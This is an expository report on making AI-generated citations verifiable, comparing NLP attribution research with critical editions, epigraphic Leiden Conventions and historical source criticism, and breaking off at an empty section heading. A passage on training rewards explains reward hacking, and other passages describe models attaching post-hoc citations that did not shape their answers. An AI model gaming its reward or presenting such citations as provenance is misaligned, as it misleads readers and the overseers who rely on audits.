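# Scholarly source criticism as a model for verifiable AI writing

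## What it means for AI writing to be verifiable

Verifiable writing lets a reader trace each statement to a source and confirm that the source supports it. Historians make this possible with footnotes, editors of old texts with notes on how the surviving copies differ, and lawyers with references to the exact page of a court decision. Chatbots and AI search engines now attach references to their answers, and researchers in natural language processing have developed tests for these references. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) took the word "verifiability" from Wikipedia's content policy and applied it to AI search. They wrote that citations should fully support every statement about the external world, and that each citation should support the statement it accompanies. Even "The Pope is Catholic" should carry a source, they said, because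 what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

Citations can raise readers' trust in an answer even when they are irrelevant to it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put ten questions each to a chatbot and rate how much they trusted the answers. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one or five relevant links, and some saw links drawn at random from other people's questions. Random links raised trust, and relevant links raised it more. Participants used the mouse to inspect a reference on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, just under 10 percent. The stakes were low, as participants were paid two dollars and could ask any question they liked. People who depend on an answer may well check more.

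### Five questions about a cited claim

In this report, a claim is a single statement that a reader can check on its own against a source. A sentence is often the wrong unit to check, because it can contain several claims or only part of one. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "He was 25 years old", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. Replacing "he" with "George Harrison" is not enough, because the sentence still lacks a date. A reader can check the claim that Harrison was 25 when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out.

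Suppose an AI system writes that cholera killed 212 people in the town of Aldmere in 1849, and cites page 88 of Thomas Reed's *History of Aldmere* (1902). The town, the book and the number are invented for this example. The citation can fail in five ways.

| Question | An invented failure |
|---|---|
| Existence: does the source exist? | Thomas Reed never wrote a history of Aldmere, and neither did anyone else. |
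| Reference: is the reference correct? | The book exists, but it came out in 1920 and the passage is on page 188. |
| Support: does the source support the claim? | Page 88 gives 212 as the number who fell ill, not the number who died. |
| Reliability: is the source itself reliable and still valid? | Page 88 does give 212 deaths, but Reed copied the number from a newspaper that corrected it a week later. |
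| Use: did the writer use the source? | The model produced the number from its training data and attached Reed's book afterwards because it happened to agree. |

A fabricated citation refers to a work or court decision that does not exist, while a citation error gets a detail such as the author, date or page wrong. The two can be hard to tell apart, since a reference with enough wrong details no longer points to anything. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites Ansari's hand count of 100 fabricated references in papers from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Of these references, 66 were entirely invented and 27 came from corrupting some of the details. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) separates fabrications from errors by whether the faulty reference still leads to a real publication.

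A source supports a claim if, read in context, it gives adequate grounds for that claim. Citing a real source that does not support the claim is a quotation error, a term from research on medical journals that covers paraphrase as well as words in quotation marks. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) repeats two examples from an early investigation. In a minor error, an article referred to "42 patients" when its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a major one, an article made a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome but cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) draws the same distinction in law, using the terms fabrication, which a database lookup will mostly catch, and misrepresentation, where the case is real and someone has to read it to catch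 the error.

Linking a generated claim to a source that supports it is called attribution. Under Rashkin and colleagues' test, which an ordinary reader can apply, a passage *P* supports a claim *s* if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*." The test works well for plain facts but is harder to apply when the claim needs a step of reasoning. In their example, a passage that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes is cited for the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader has to do the addition and know that these three films make up the trilogy. "Adequate grounds" always leaves some room for this kind of judgement.

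A claim can pass the "according to" test and still be false, because the source may be wrong. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures. A source can also become unreliable after it is cited, as when a later court overrules a decision or a journal retracts a paper. Secondary quotation, in which an author cites a review article for a result that another paper reported, is harder to classify as a problem of support or of reliability. The review does contain the claim, but many of the investigators whose work Baethge and Jergas pooled count this as an error, partly because the reader does not find the claim in its original form.

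Whether the writer used the source depends on how the text was produced. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) set three conditions for a faithful citation of a document *a* for a statement *s*: *a* is among the documents the model retrieved, *a* supports *s*, and *a* had a causal influence on *s*. They illustrate the last condition with a model that is asked for the capital of Germany. The model can produce "Berlin" from its training alone, then find a retrieved page that names Berlin as the capital, and cite it. The citation is correct even though the page had no influence on the answer. They call this post-rationalisation, and the printed answer looks the same as one that came from the page.

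Researchers use "faithfulness" inconsistently. Some call an answer faithful when its sources support it. Here, "support" refers to that property, and "citation faithfulness" means only that the model used the cited source in producing the claim.

The questions take more work to answer going down the table. A reader can confirm that a source exists by looking in a catalogue, and that the reference is accurate by comparing a few details. Checking support requires reading the passage, and judging reliability requires knowing what else has appeared on the subject. A patient reader with a good library can do all of that, but cannot establish whether the model used the source, because the evidence lies in the model's behaviour, which the finished page does not record. Passing an early test does not show that a citation would pass the later ones. *CiteCheck* (2026), which presents a tool for confirming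 that cited works exist and that their details are right, describes such checks as complementing the verification of claims rather than replacing it.

All five questions assume there is a citation to check. A text can also fail by omitting a citation where one is due, which is easy to overlook. Baethge and Jergas note that none of the 46 studies they pooled reported on missing references.

### How a language model produces a citation

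A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by predicting one small piece at a time. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on getting these programs to cite evidence and sorts the methods by where the evidence comes from.

The simplest method is to let the model write from memory, using only the numerical parameters set in training and no source document. It produces both the claim and the reference as likely continuations of the text so far. *GhostCite* (2026) explains that the results look so convincing because academic references follow rigid templates, which a model can reproduce even when the cited work does not exist. Human authors get references wrong too, but typically through carelessness about a work they had in mind.

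More often, a search program first fetches passages that seem relevant, and the model then writes with those passages in its input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In other variants, the user supplies the documents or the model runs searches partway through writing. Grounded generation is the general name for AI writing that is meant to rest on supplied or retrieved documents. However, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model given documents may still answer from its parameters and add a citation that is merely plausible. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a bibliographic database can corrupt the records while processing them. Models given real search results also still invent some of the web addresses they provide.

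A system can also write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. The sources it finds may fully support the answer, but they cannot have shaped it, so Wallat and colleagues classify such citations as unfaithful by design.

"Deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with references, chain many of these steps together. One component summarises web pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares the process to a game of telephone and lists what can go wrong at each handover. A component can state something that none of its inputs supports, rely on a note that has already lost its citation, drop a citation, or carry over only some of the sources it used. A reader who finds an unsupported sentence in the final report cannot tell which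 of these happened, and so does not know whether to restore a true sentence's lost reference or delete an invented claim.

### Training signals and audits

A freshly trained language model only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows a large model continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then rambling text about Florida, gambling law and the calendar. A post-trained model gives the name and the dates in office, then stops. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, train it towards answers that people prefer, and have it attempt tasks whose results a program can check.

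The latter two commonly work through a reward, a number that scores each answer the model tries. Training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the subject, contrasts two ways of getting the number. A fixed rule can compute it, for instance by comparing a sum with the known result, which takes little computation and gives the same score every time. Or a second model can estimate it, which is the usual choice for qualities like helpfulness that no rule captures. Because the estimate is only approximate, the model in training can learn to exploit its errors. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training while doing worse at what it was meant to measure.

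Rewards for citation tend to mix the two. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes one such reward for a deep research model. Software extracts the claims from a report and computes what share of the cited labels match passages in the system's store. A language model judge then rates how well the cited passages support each claim, giving 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim with no citation gets 1 if the judge decides that it needed none, and 0 otherwise. Of the five questions, the label check covers existence in a narrow sense, and the judge covers support. Neither tests whether the passage is reliable or whether the model used it.

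A reward of this kind is a training signal, a score or example that changes a model's behaviour during training. An audit checks finished text by a stated procedure and yields an error rate, which readers can use to judge how far to trust the output. It doesn't change the model. In an early audit by Liu and colleagues, 34 people checked answers from four search engines against the pages they cited and found full support for only about half the sentences. The same test can serve both purposes, but the requirements differ. A training signal has to score an enormous number of drafts, so each score must take little time and computation, and it can be somewhat noisy. An auditor can take a small sample and spend an hour on a single footnote. An audit also loses much of its value if it repeats the measure the model trained on, since a model that had learned to exploit that measure would pass.

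### Four views of what would make AI writing trustworthy

Some think that scholarly practice is the right model, because historians, editors and lawyers have long had to let sceptical strangers check their work. *Academic Citation*, a guide to historical research, describes references as a control that makes arguments "verifiable, reconstructable, and criticizable".

Others think automatic measures of support are enough, because the form of the note hardly matters if a program can test every claim against its source. Much of the technical work takes this approach, and *PaperTrail* (2026) observes that most systems treat attribution as a back-end or benchmarking problem.

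A more sceptical view is that readers learn little from a citation unless the model used the cited source to produce its answer. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) call a citation marker "a promise about provenance", which a model does not keep by citing a source that merely happens to agree with its answer.

The last view places trust in accountable people and gives notation a minor role. Lawyers have a professional duty to verify what they cite, so a New York judge could sanction two of them in 2023 over cases that ChatGPT had invented. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) was prepared with the help of generative models, but its author accepts full responsibility for it.

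Very few people have explicitly proposed that AI text should carry a scholarly apparatus, the notes in which an editor records variant readings and the reasons for choosing among them. *Leiden Conventions for LLM Output* proposes using the marks with which scholars of inscriptions show restored and doubtful letters, but it is a short blog post and does not test the idea. Berry (2026), in *LLMbench*, adapts the principle of editions that print variants together to compare differing outputs of language models, as an aid to close reading. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026), in *HistoRAG*, build historical method into a retrieval system for a magazine archive, and remark that nobody had yet done so systematically. Most research that joins AI and scholarly editing uses AI to help produce editions, and Pollin et al. (2025) list eight ways in which language models can do this.

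Computer scientists have developed something similar without drawing on the humanities. *TROVE* (2025) labels each sentence by its relation to its source, such as direct quotation, compression or inference, and *GenProve* (2026) trains models to supply labels of this kind as they write. Part of the case for scholarly practice therefore has to rest on what each practice allows a reader to check and how much of that a machine could be made to do.

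## The case for the critical edition as a model

Almost no ancient Greek or Latin literature survives in its author's hand. Modern readers depend on copies of copies, most made many centuries later, and the copies disagree. A critical edition prints a single text, with the editor's notes, called the critical apparatus, at the foot of the page. Digital libraries of classical texts routinely leave these notes out. The classicist Damon, in *Beyond Variants*, thinks that nobody can read a classical text responsibly without them, and repeats the textual critic Michael Reeve's warning that readers may trust electronic texts "further than any text merits". An AI answer drawn from several documents also reads as a single, uniform text. The case for using the critical edition as a model is that an apparatus would show readers which words came from a source and which the AI supplied.

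### From manuscripts to a text

An editor begins with collation, comparing the surviving manuscripts word by word and listing every difference. The editor then works out how the manuscripts, or witnesses, are related. Shared mistakes are better evidence of this than shared correct readings, which show little because any number of scribes can copy the same word correctly. If two manuscripts contain the same odd error, one scribe probably made it and both descend from that scribe's copy, so they count as one witness to the passage rather than two.

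The editor uses these groups to draw a stemma, or family tree. At the top is the archetype, the copy from which all the surviving ones descend. It can be much later than the author. Petronius' *Satyrica* dates from the first century, but Damon notes that the archetype for a large part of it is a fifteenth-century manuscript.

An editor can often use the stemma to work out what the archetype had. If the tree has three main branches and two of them agree, a scribe in the third has probably changed the text. If there are only two branches and each has a different word that makes sense, the editor needs some other argument. In Columella's treatise on farming, one branch has a word for leaving wealth to one's heirs, while the other has a word for holding on to it. The editor printed "leaving" because scribes tend to simplify what they copy, and "leaving" is harder, since the reader has to supply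 the heirs. Where no manuscript has an acceptable text, the editor can guess what the author wrote, which is called a conjecture, or declare the passage beyond repair.

Damon works through a case from the letters of Sidonius Apollinaris, a fifth-century bishop in Gaul. Sidonius says that one branch of the Po runs through Ravenna and another part flows alongside it. For that other part, manuscript F has *cetera* ("the remaining") and the other manuscripts have *certa* ("a certain"). In the stemma, capital letters stand for surviving manuscripts and Greek letters for lost ones that editors have inferred.

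```
α (archetype)
├── L
└── β
    ├── γ
    │   ├── T
    │   └── M
    └── δ
        ├── P
        └── ζ
            ├── F
            └── C
```

André Loyen, who edited the letters in 1970, printed *cetera*, the reading of manuscript F. The archetype almost certainly had *certa*, and the scribe of F changed it. If F had inherited *cetera* from the archetype, then α, β, δ and ζ would all have had it too, and the scribes of L, γ, P and C would each have had to write *certa* by mistake, independently of one another, which is extremely unlikely. By printing *cetera*, Loyen was therefore claiming that the archetype was wrong and that a scribe's alteration is the best repair available. Earlier editors had either kept *certa* or marked it as corrupt. The reasoning about the archetype depends on the manuscript tree, which another scholar was reassessing when Damon wrote.

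### What an apparatus entry contains

Loyen's note on this passage reads "cetera F : certa cett. codd.", where the last two words abbreviate the Latin for "the other manuscripts". Everything in the previous paragraph is implicit in those five words. An entry can also include the guesses of modern scholars. In the *Metamorphoses* of Apuleius, a puzzling verb turns up in the description of a ragged and filthy robber, and the entry for it, slightly shortened, is:

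> 7.5.3 reluctabant F, def. Armini … : relucebant uel relucitabant Gruterus

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 7.5.3 | The place in the text: book, chapter and section. |
| reluctabant | The lemma, the word that the editor has printed in the text. |
| F | A siglum (plural sigla), a letter that stands for a manuscript. This F is the archetype of all the surviving copies of Apuleius' novel and has nothing to do with the F of Sidonius. |
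| def. Armini | The scholar Armini defended the word, taking it to mean "gleamed". |
| : | A divider between the printed reading and the alternatives. |
| relucebant uel relucitabant | Two alternatives. *Uel* means "or". |
| Gruterus | Jan Gruter, who conjectured both. |

The omitted words give two more explanations of the verb, including that the robber's clothes "were having a wrestling match". The editor kept the manuscript's reading but showed that three scholars disagree about its meaning and that a fourth would replace it. Editors present their own conjectures in the same way. In his edition of Vegetius, a Roman writer on warfare, Reeve printed the transmitted word *duritia* and asked in the apparatus whether it should be *duritate*, which would give a more regular rhythm.

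The Text Encoding Initiative (TEI), which publishes the standard guidelines for encoding scholarly texts, treats the apparatus as a store of variant readings. Damon calls this a trivialisation. For her the apparatus is a store of arguments about variants, containing whatever a reader needs to judge the editor's decisions. Her best evidence is the first line of a poem by Ovid in which a lover addresses the Dawn. Five modern editors all print the preposition *a*, although the principal manuscripts omit it. With the preposition, the verb is in the present tense, so Dawn is coming and the poem is a plea for her to delay. Without it, the verb is in the perfect, so Dawn has already come and the poem is a reproach. Anyone comparing only the five printed texts would see no sign of a problem, because they all agree. Damon also used a program to compare a published text with the three principal manuscripts.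 The output showed that the edition has *a* and the manuscripts do not, but it didn't show that some lesser manuscripts have the word, or give the reasons for printing it.

A list of links beneath an AI answer is closer to the program's report than to an editor's note. It shows which documents the system found, but not why one document's figure should be preferred to another's. On Damon's view, an apparatus for AI writing would have to give that reason. It would also have to be easier to read than the classical kind, since people who seldom open links won't work through Latin abbreviations. Damon admits that readers have to decode a classical apparatus using theories explained elsewhere.

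Some scholars reject the aim of reconstructing one best text. In material philology, each manuscript is worth studying as an object and every variant is equally interesting. Kapitan (2025), in *A digital perspective on the role of a stemma*, takes a middle position, using computer-generated stemmas of an Old Norse saga as a starting point for asking how and why the text changed as people copied it. Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question usually wants one answer, so the older kind of edition, which reconstructs one text, is the better model. But when the documents conflict, an apparatus can preserve the version that the answer left out.

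### The Leiden Conventions

An inscription or papyrus usually survives in a single copy, so its editor deals more with damage than with disagreement between copies. Before the 1930s, editors used competing sets of signs for worn, missing and restored letters. In 1931 scholars meeting in Leiden agreed on a common system, which others have since revised. The system now has a machine-readable equivalent in EpiDoc, which adapts the TEI's XML scheme for inscriptions and papyri. XML is a format that puts labels in angle brackets around stretches of text. Most of the examples below are Latin inscriptions from *Krummrey-Panciera & EpiDoc Encoding*, the Eastern Necropolis of Concordia's table showing each sign beside its XML.

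| Sign | Meaning | Example | EpiDoc encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| [abc] | Lost letters that the editor has restored | Apollini sa[crum] | `<supplied reason="lost">crum</supplied>` |
| [abc?] | A restoration that the editor doubts (a later addition) | Bon[ifatius?] | `<supplied reason="lost" cert="low">ifatius</supplied>` |
| a(bc) | An abbreviation that the editor has written out | co(n)s(ulibus) | `<expan>co<ex>n</ex>s<ex>ulibus</ex></expan>` |
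| ⟨abc⟩ | Letters that the carver left out and the editor has added | huma⟨na⟩rum | `<supplied reason="omitted">na</supplied>` |
| {abc} | Letters that the carver added by mistake | dedika{ra}runt | `<surplus>ra</surplus>` |
| ạ | A damaged letter that would be ambiguous out of context | Sancịo | `<unclear>i</unclear>` |
| [...] | Lost letters, one dot for each, not restored | [...]icius | `<gap reason="lost" quantity="3" unit="character"/>` |
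| [---] | An unknown number of lost letters, not restored | [---]imo | `<gap reason="lost" extent="unknown" unit="character"/>` |
| ⟦abc⟧ | Letters that someone erased in antiquity | ⟦P. Septimio Getae⟧ | `<del rend="erasure">P. Septimio Getae</del>` |

The dot has the strictest rule. *Conventions in Editing* (Dow 1969) requires editors to ignore context when deciding whether to use it. If the middle of a round Greek letter has worn away, the letter could be a theta or an omicron, and the editor should dot it even when only one of them would make a word. Dow wants readers to decide for themselves how much weight the context deserves.

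Square brackets have caused more trouble, because the Leiden system didn't specify how sure an editor must be before filling them. The stricter view, which Dow names after the epigraphist Johannes Kirchner, allows only virtually certain restorations in the text. Benjamin Meritt wanted more freedom. He argued that a conjecture is easiest to assess in its place and that the brackets protect an intelligent reader. In one year's list of the cities that paid tribute to Athens, Meritt and his colleagues restored eighteen complete lines of names and amounts where no letters survive. Dow objected that such conjectures look exactly like safe restorations in print, and that readers who can't tell them apart may stop believing either. He knew of one historian who accepted "only what is on the stone" in the whole edition. Dow proposed adding a small question mark to restorations that are probable but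 not certain.

Brackets also get lost when people quote a text. Dow describes an encyclopedia article by Johann Oehler that quoted two Athenian inscriptions without them. In one word, every letter but the last was an earlier scholar's restoration, and an editor whom Oehler cited in support of it had explicitly rejected it. Readers may also overlook brackets that are there, which the classicist David Sedley called "bracket blindness", according to a passage from Voula Tsouna's *The Ethics of Philodemus* (2007) reproduced in Kalosyni's *Discussion on Philodemus Fragments* (2024). Labels on AI text would also risk being dropped or overlooked, and people copy and paste AI text all the time.

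A set of signs also works only if everyone reads it in the same way. For most of a century, pointed brackets in editions of Greek inscriptions told the reader to delete the letters inside. After the Leiden agreement, they usually meant that the editor had added them. XML avoids this confusion by naming each operation in words. It can also hold details that a bracket cannot, such as the name of the person responsible for a conjecture, for which the Text Encoding Initiative's *Supplied text* has an attribute called `resp`. Loyen's note on Sidonius could be encoded like this:

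```
<app>
  <lem wit="#F">cetera</lem>
  <rdg wit="#L #T #M #P #C">certa</rdg>
</app>
```

Bodard (2025), in *Aligning EpiDoc with Krummrey-Panciera 1980*, points out that one encoded file can produce both an interpreted text and a diplomatic one, which shows only what is on the stone. A reader of AI writing could similarly hide everything except the quotations.

Language models can already produce this encoding with some success. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automatic Generation of EpiDoc TEI* gave three models from 2025 the transcriptions of nine inscriptions from Uthina in North Africa and asked for EpiDoc XML. GPT-5 did best overall, and all three filled in the attributes more accurately when their instructions included worked examples. A human editor had already decided which letters were missing, so the models only had to translate the signs into XML.

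### An AI answer with editorial marks

The blog post *Leiden Conventions for LLM Output* proposed these signs for AI text. Plain text would mark wording taken directly from a source, square brackets an inference, dots low confidence, dashes a known gap, and double brackets content that a filter had removed. The nearest scholarly counterpart, *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026), does not use the Leiden signs. It would describe individual segments of a text under six headings: form, generation, evaluation, intent, control and traceability. These headings cover the AI system's part in producing a passage, whereas the blog post's signs show how the passage relates to the evidence.

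The cholera outbreak in the invented town of Aldmere can show how the signs might work. Suppose that a model has three documents: page 88 of Reed's history, a summary of the 1851 census and a poor scan of the minutes of the board of health. It is asked how bad the outbreak was. A marked answer might read:

> In 1849 "two hundred and twelve persons perished of the cholera" in Aldmere, the first of them in Mill Street. [About one resident in twenty died.] The board of health closed the street's pump on 12̣ September, by which time [---] people had fallen ill.

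| Words in the answer | Status | Apparatus |
|---|---|---|
| "two hundred and twelve persons perished of the cholera" | Quoted | Reed, p. 88. |
| the first of them in Mill Street | Paraphrased | Reed, p. 88: "the sickness appeared first among the families of Mill Street". |
| [About one resident in twenty died.] | Inferred | 212 deaths (Reed) out of 4,240 inhabitants (census). Assumes that the population changed little between 1849 and 1851 and that all the dead were residents. |
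| 12̣ September | Uncertain | Board minutes. The second digit is blurred and could be a 7. |
| [---] | Missing | None of the three documents gives the number of cases. |

The blog post has no sign for paraphrase, and neither did the Leiden scholars, since an epigrapher copies letters rather than rewording them. Here, quotation marks set off the exact words and paraphrase is left unmarked. That is a weakness, because most AI writing from sources is paraphrase. The paraphrase in this answer is also slightly wrong, because Reed says where people first fell ill, which may not be where they first died. The label "paraphrased" is accurate but doesn't reveal the error. The apparatus is more useful here than the signs, because a reader can find the error by comparing the answer with Reed's words in the right-hand column.

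The dashes address a different risk. Without them, a model could have written that 600 people had fallen ill, and the sentence would have read just as smoothly.

### Where the analogy breaks down

An epigrapher who puts a letter in square brackets has looked at the stone and seen that the letter is gone. When a language model labels its own sentence as quoted or inferred, it predicts the label just as it predicted the sentence, so the label may be right but also needs checking.

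Human editors also predict words, which makes the contrast with language models less sharp. In *Text and Context in Transcribing Papyri*, Youtie (1966) describes how someone transcribing a damaged papyrus guesses the next word from an idea of what the scribe meant to say, then checks the guess against the ink. If the guess makes the traces legible, "it ceases to be a prediction and becomes a reading". If not, the transcriber drops it and tries another. Youtie thought all reading works this way, only much faster.

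Editors also use signs inconsistently. Youtie found it difficult, if not impossible, for two people to agree on which letters to dot, and wrote that an editor cannot even agree with himself from one day to the next. He concluded that dots give an idea of how the editor reacted to the writing but do not guarantee an accurate transcription, and that whoever uses the text takes on responsibility for it. Scholars have found these noisy labels useful for decades, so the noise is no reason to rule out the critical edition as a model.

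The papyrus matters more. Youtie's transcriber tests every guess against it, the guess cannot alter it, and a later scholar can examine it again and disagree. When an AI system writes from supplied documents, those documents can serve the same purpose. A separate program can search Reed's page for the quoted words and attach the label itself, without relying on the model. Confirming that a paraphrase is fair or an inference is sound is harder, but the evidence is available. When a model writes from memory, there is no source to check. In the blog post's hypothetical example, a model reports "I found this in the training data", but a model normally can't consult its training documents as it writes.

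Gaps are hard to mark even when there are documents. An epigrapher can see a break in a stone and often measure how many letters would fit, but nothing on Reed's page shows that the number of the sick is missing. To print the dashes, the model has to identify the question and then establish that none of its documents contains the answer.

### Models that restore ancient texts

Some AI systems already help epigraphers fill gaps in damaged inscriptions. A human editor who has examined the evidence marks the damage with brackets, and the model proposes letters to go inside them. Everything the model contributes is therefore labelled as restoration from the start.

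Aeneas is a system of this kind for Latin inscriptions, trained on more than 176,000 of them. According to Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025), it produces a ranked list of restorations and retrieves parallels, which are other inscriptions with similar wording or origins. For gaps of up to ten characters, the correct restoration was among its top 20 suggestions 73 percent of the time. The figure fell to 58 percent when Aeneas was not given the length of the gap. Twenty-three people with experience of inscriptions restored texts from a set of 60 and estimated when and where they were written, first alone and then with its help. They did best when they had both its parallels and its predictions.

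In *AI for the ancient world*, Evans (2025) reports that these historians found the parallels a useful starting point for research in 90 percent of cases. Evans, a historian, thinks restoration is probably the least useful feature in practice, because it is as likely as a human scholar's speculation to lead unwary readers to unsafe conclusions. A historian can, however, read a parallel and judge whether it fits. In the terms of the critical edition, the retrieved parallels are material for an argument, and a restoration without them is an unsupported conjecture.

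Newer models predict missing text more accurately. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026), in *Stoicheia*, present a model for ancient Greek and compare it with the Greek version of Aeneas on 3,000 gaps of one to ten characters. The new model's first suggestion was exactly right 74.5 percent of the time, against 64.0 percent for Aeneas. On six recently edited inscriptions that could not have been in either model's training data, the new model scored 64.4 percent and Aeneas 53.0 percent. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland made the gaps by hiding letters that survive, so the scores do not show how well either model would do on real damage.

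They also took into account that a model trained on published editions may simply repeat an earlier scholar's restoration, which doesn't help an editor who wants to test it. They released ten versions trained on different parts of Greek literature, so that any passage in their collection is absent from the training data of at least one version, and an eleventh trained without inscriptions or papyri. They caution that a version may still have been trained on a commentary on the passage or a paraphrase of it.

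Stoicheia always gives an answer, and its creators have not tested whether its confidence matches its accuracy. They contrast it with an older rule-based program that marks Greek vowels as long or short. The older program leaves 40 percent of the doubtful vowels in their test unmarked, because its rules do not settle them. Stoicheia marks every one and gets 93 percent right, but an editor cannot tell which 7 percent are wrong. Stoicheia cannot leave a gap, which is one of the most useful signs in the Leiden system.

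Cullhed and Thörn Cleland warn that suggested readings can gain "unearned authority". The danger, they write, is "not that it is wrong but that it is fluent". A scholar may adopt a restoration without any independent argument, and others may then cite it as though it rested on evidence. Dow made much the same point about human restorers in 1969, noting that others may copy a restoration for years once it is in print. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland are not greatly alarmed, because classicists have been dealing with forgeries and bold conjectures since antiquity. Most people who use a chatbot have had no such training, and its answers usually lack the brackets that mark an editor's restorations.

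## The case for historical source criticism as a model

A critical edition shows readers what a document contains, but the document may be forged, mistaken or dishonest. Historians therefore practise source criticism, which means asking where a source came from, whether it is genuine, whether its author relied on someone else's account, and how far to believe it. This matters for AI writing because a model can quote its sources accurately and still mislead the reader if the sources are poor or all derive from a single source.

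Historians usually trace modern source criticism to Leopold von Ranke, who in 1824 published a history of the Latin and Germanic peoples, with a separate volume criticising earlier historians. Classical scholars already had techniques for comparing manuscripts, and Ranke applied similar ones to works of history. His best-known target was Francesco Guicciardini, who held high office during the Italian wars he described. Readers had treated Guicciardini as a witness, but Ranke showed that he had taken much of his narrative from other books, so in those passages he was no better a witness than anyone else who had read the same books.

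Ernst Bernheim in Germany (1889) and Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos in France (1898) turned source criticism into rules for students. When two sources disagree, the historian should prefer the expert or the eyewitness. Agreement between two independent sources makes each more reliable. The rule that historians can consider an event proved if all the sources agree about it was too lenient, because such agreement often comes from authors copying one another. Later manuals gave tests for judging each statement on its own.

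### Examining a source

Suppose someone finds a letter in which a physician in Aldmere, the invented town from the earlier examples, tells his brother that cholera has killed "above two hundred". In external criticism, a historian would ask who wrote the letter, when and where, and whether the surviving text is the original or a copy that a grandchild edited. If the paper dates from the 1870s, the letter is a late copy or a forgery.

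Internal criticism examines a document's contents by asking what its author could have known and what he wanted the reader to believe. A physician who treated only the families of Mill Street could count the dead there but would have to guess the number for the rest of the town. If he was campaigning for a new water supply, he also had a reason to report a high number.

Historians judge each statement separately, because a document can be reliable on one point and worthless on another. In *Understanding History*, Louis Gottschalk imagines an advertisement for "A and B Coffee", sold at an unusual price by any reliable grocer. A historian may doubt that the price was unusual or the grocers reliable, but can safely conclude that the brand existed.

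A primary source comes from someone who took part in an event or saw it, and a derivative source repeats what others reported. Historians use second-hand accounts that a court might reject, because often nothing else survives. Gottschalk advises them to ask whose testimony such an account rests on and whether its author repeated it accurately, then to test the original testimony as if it had survived by itself.

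Two Scandinavian textbooks, by Torsten Thurén (1997) and Sebastian Olden-Jørgensen (1998), list a few principles of source criticism, including four criteria. These principles apply to web pages as readily as to letters.

| Criterion | Question | Example for a web page |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Is the source what it appears to be? | Did the health ministry publish this page, or did someone imitate its website? |
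| Time | How soon after the event did the author record it? | Did the author write during the outbreak or ten years later? |
| Independence | Did the author have separate access to the facts? | Did the reporter attend the trial or rewrite an agency story? |
| Tendency | Did the author have an interest in a particular version? | Does the reviewer earn a commission on sales? |

A strongly biased source can still be useful. If the campaigning physician and a mayor worried about trade both put the dead at about two hundred, their agreement is good evidence, because the mayor had reason to give a lower number.

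### Why independence matters

The value of independence is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose a historian thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. Then a report of it turns up, of a kind that is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

```
odds after = odds before × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)
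           = 1 × 4
           = 4 to 1
```

If two more people with separate access to the facts give reports of the same quality, each report multiplies the odds by 4 again. The odds are then 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which leaves a chance of about 1.5 percent that the claim is false.

Suppose instead that the second and third writers copied the first. They would have copied the report whether it was true or not, so each copy multiplies the odds by 1. The odds stay at 4 to 1, and the chance that the claim is false stays at 20 percent, however many copies there are. Writers who check a report a little before repeating it add more evidence than copyists but less than independent writers. If the second and third writers were each twice as likely to repeat the report if it was true as if it was false, the odds would be 4 × 2 × 2, or 16 to 1. Historians rarely have real figures for this formula,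 but it explains why they count the separate origins of a claim rather than the documents that repeat it.

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether a new household filter removes 99 percent of the lead from tap water, and the system says yes, citing a newspaper, a trade magazine and a shopping guide. All three pages exist and support the claim. A reward that scores only support, like the one *DR Tulu* describes, would give each citation full marks. But all three writers reworded the manufacturer's press release, so the reader has one source but believes there are three. The manufacturer would probably have announced an impressive figure whether or not it was true, so even the first report should get a factor closer to 1 than to 4.

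As with manuscripts, shared mistakes can reveal that pages depend on one another, for instance if three pages misspell a testing laboratory's name in the same way. Careful rewording removes such clues, and so does summarising the pages with a language model. Writers can also rely on the same source without copying one another, as when three reporters who have never met attend the same briefing.

### What a footnote is for

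None of this is possible unless readers know which sources the author used. Anthony Grafton's *The Footnote* (1997) traces how historians came to cite their sources in footnotes. The practice is older than Ranke. Pierre Bayle's *Historical and Critical Dictionary* (1697) has short entries above enormous notes, in which Bayle quoted other writers and corrected their mistakes. Ranke disliked the look of notes but included them in his first book because he thought a beginner had to earn readers' confidence.

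According to Grafton, a footnote persuades readers that the historian has done the necessary work, and it names the main sources the historian actually used. A note can persuade readers without naming those sources, as the random links in Ding and colleagues' experiment did. Grafton also warns that no quantity of notes can prove every statement in the text. Notes are valuable because they let a suspicious reader check the archive. Few people do this for a whole body of work, but a libel case in London produced one very thorough example.

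### Richard Evans's audit of David Irving

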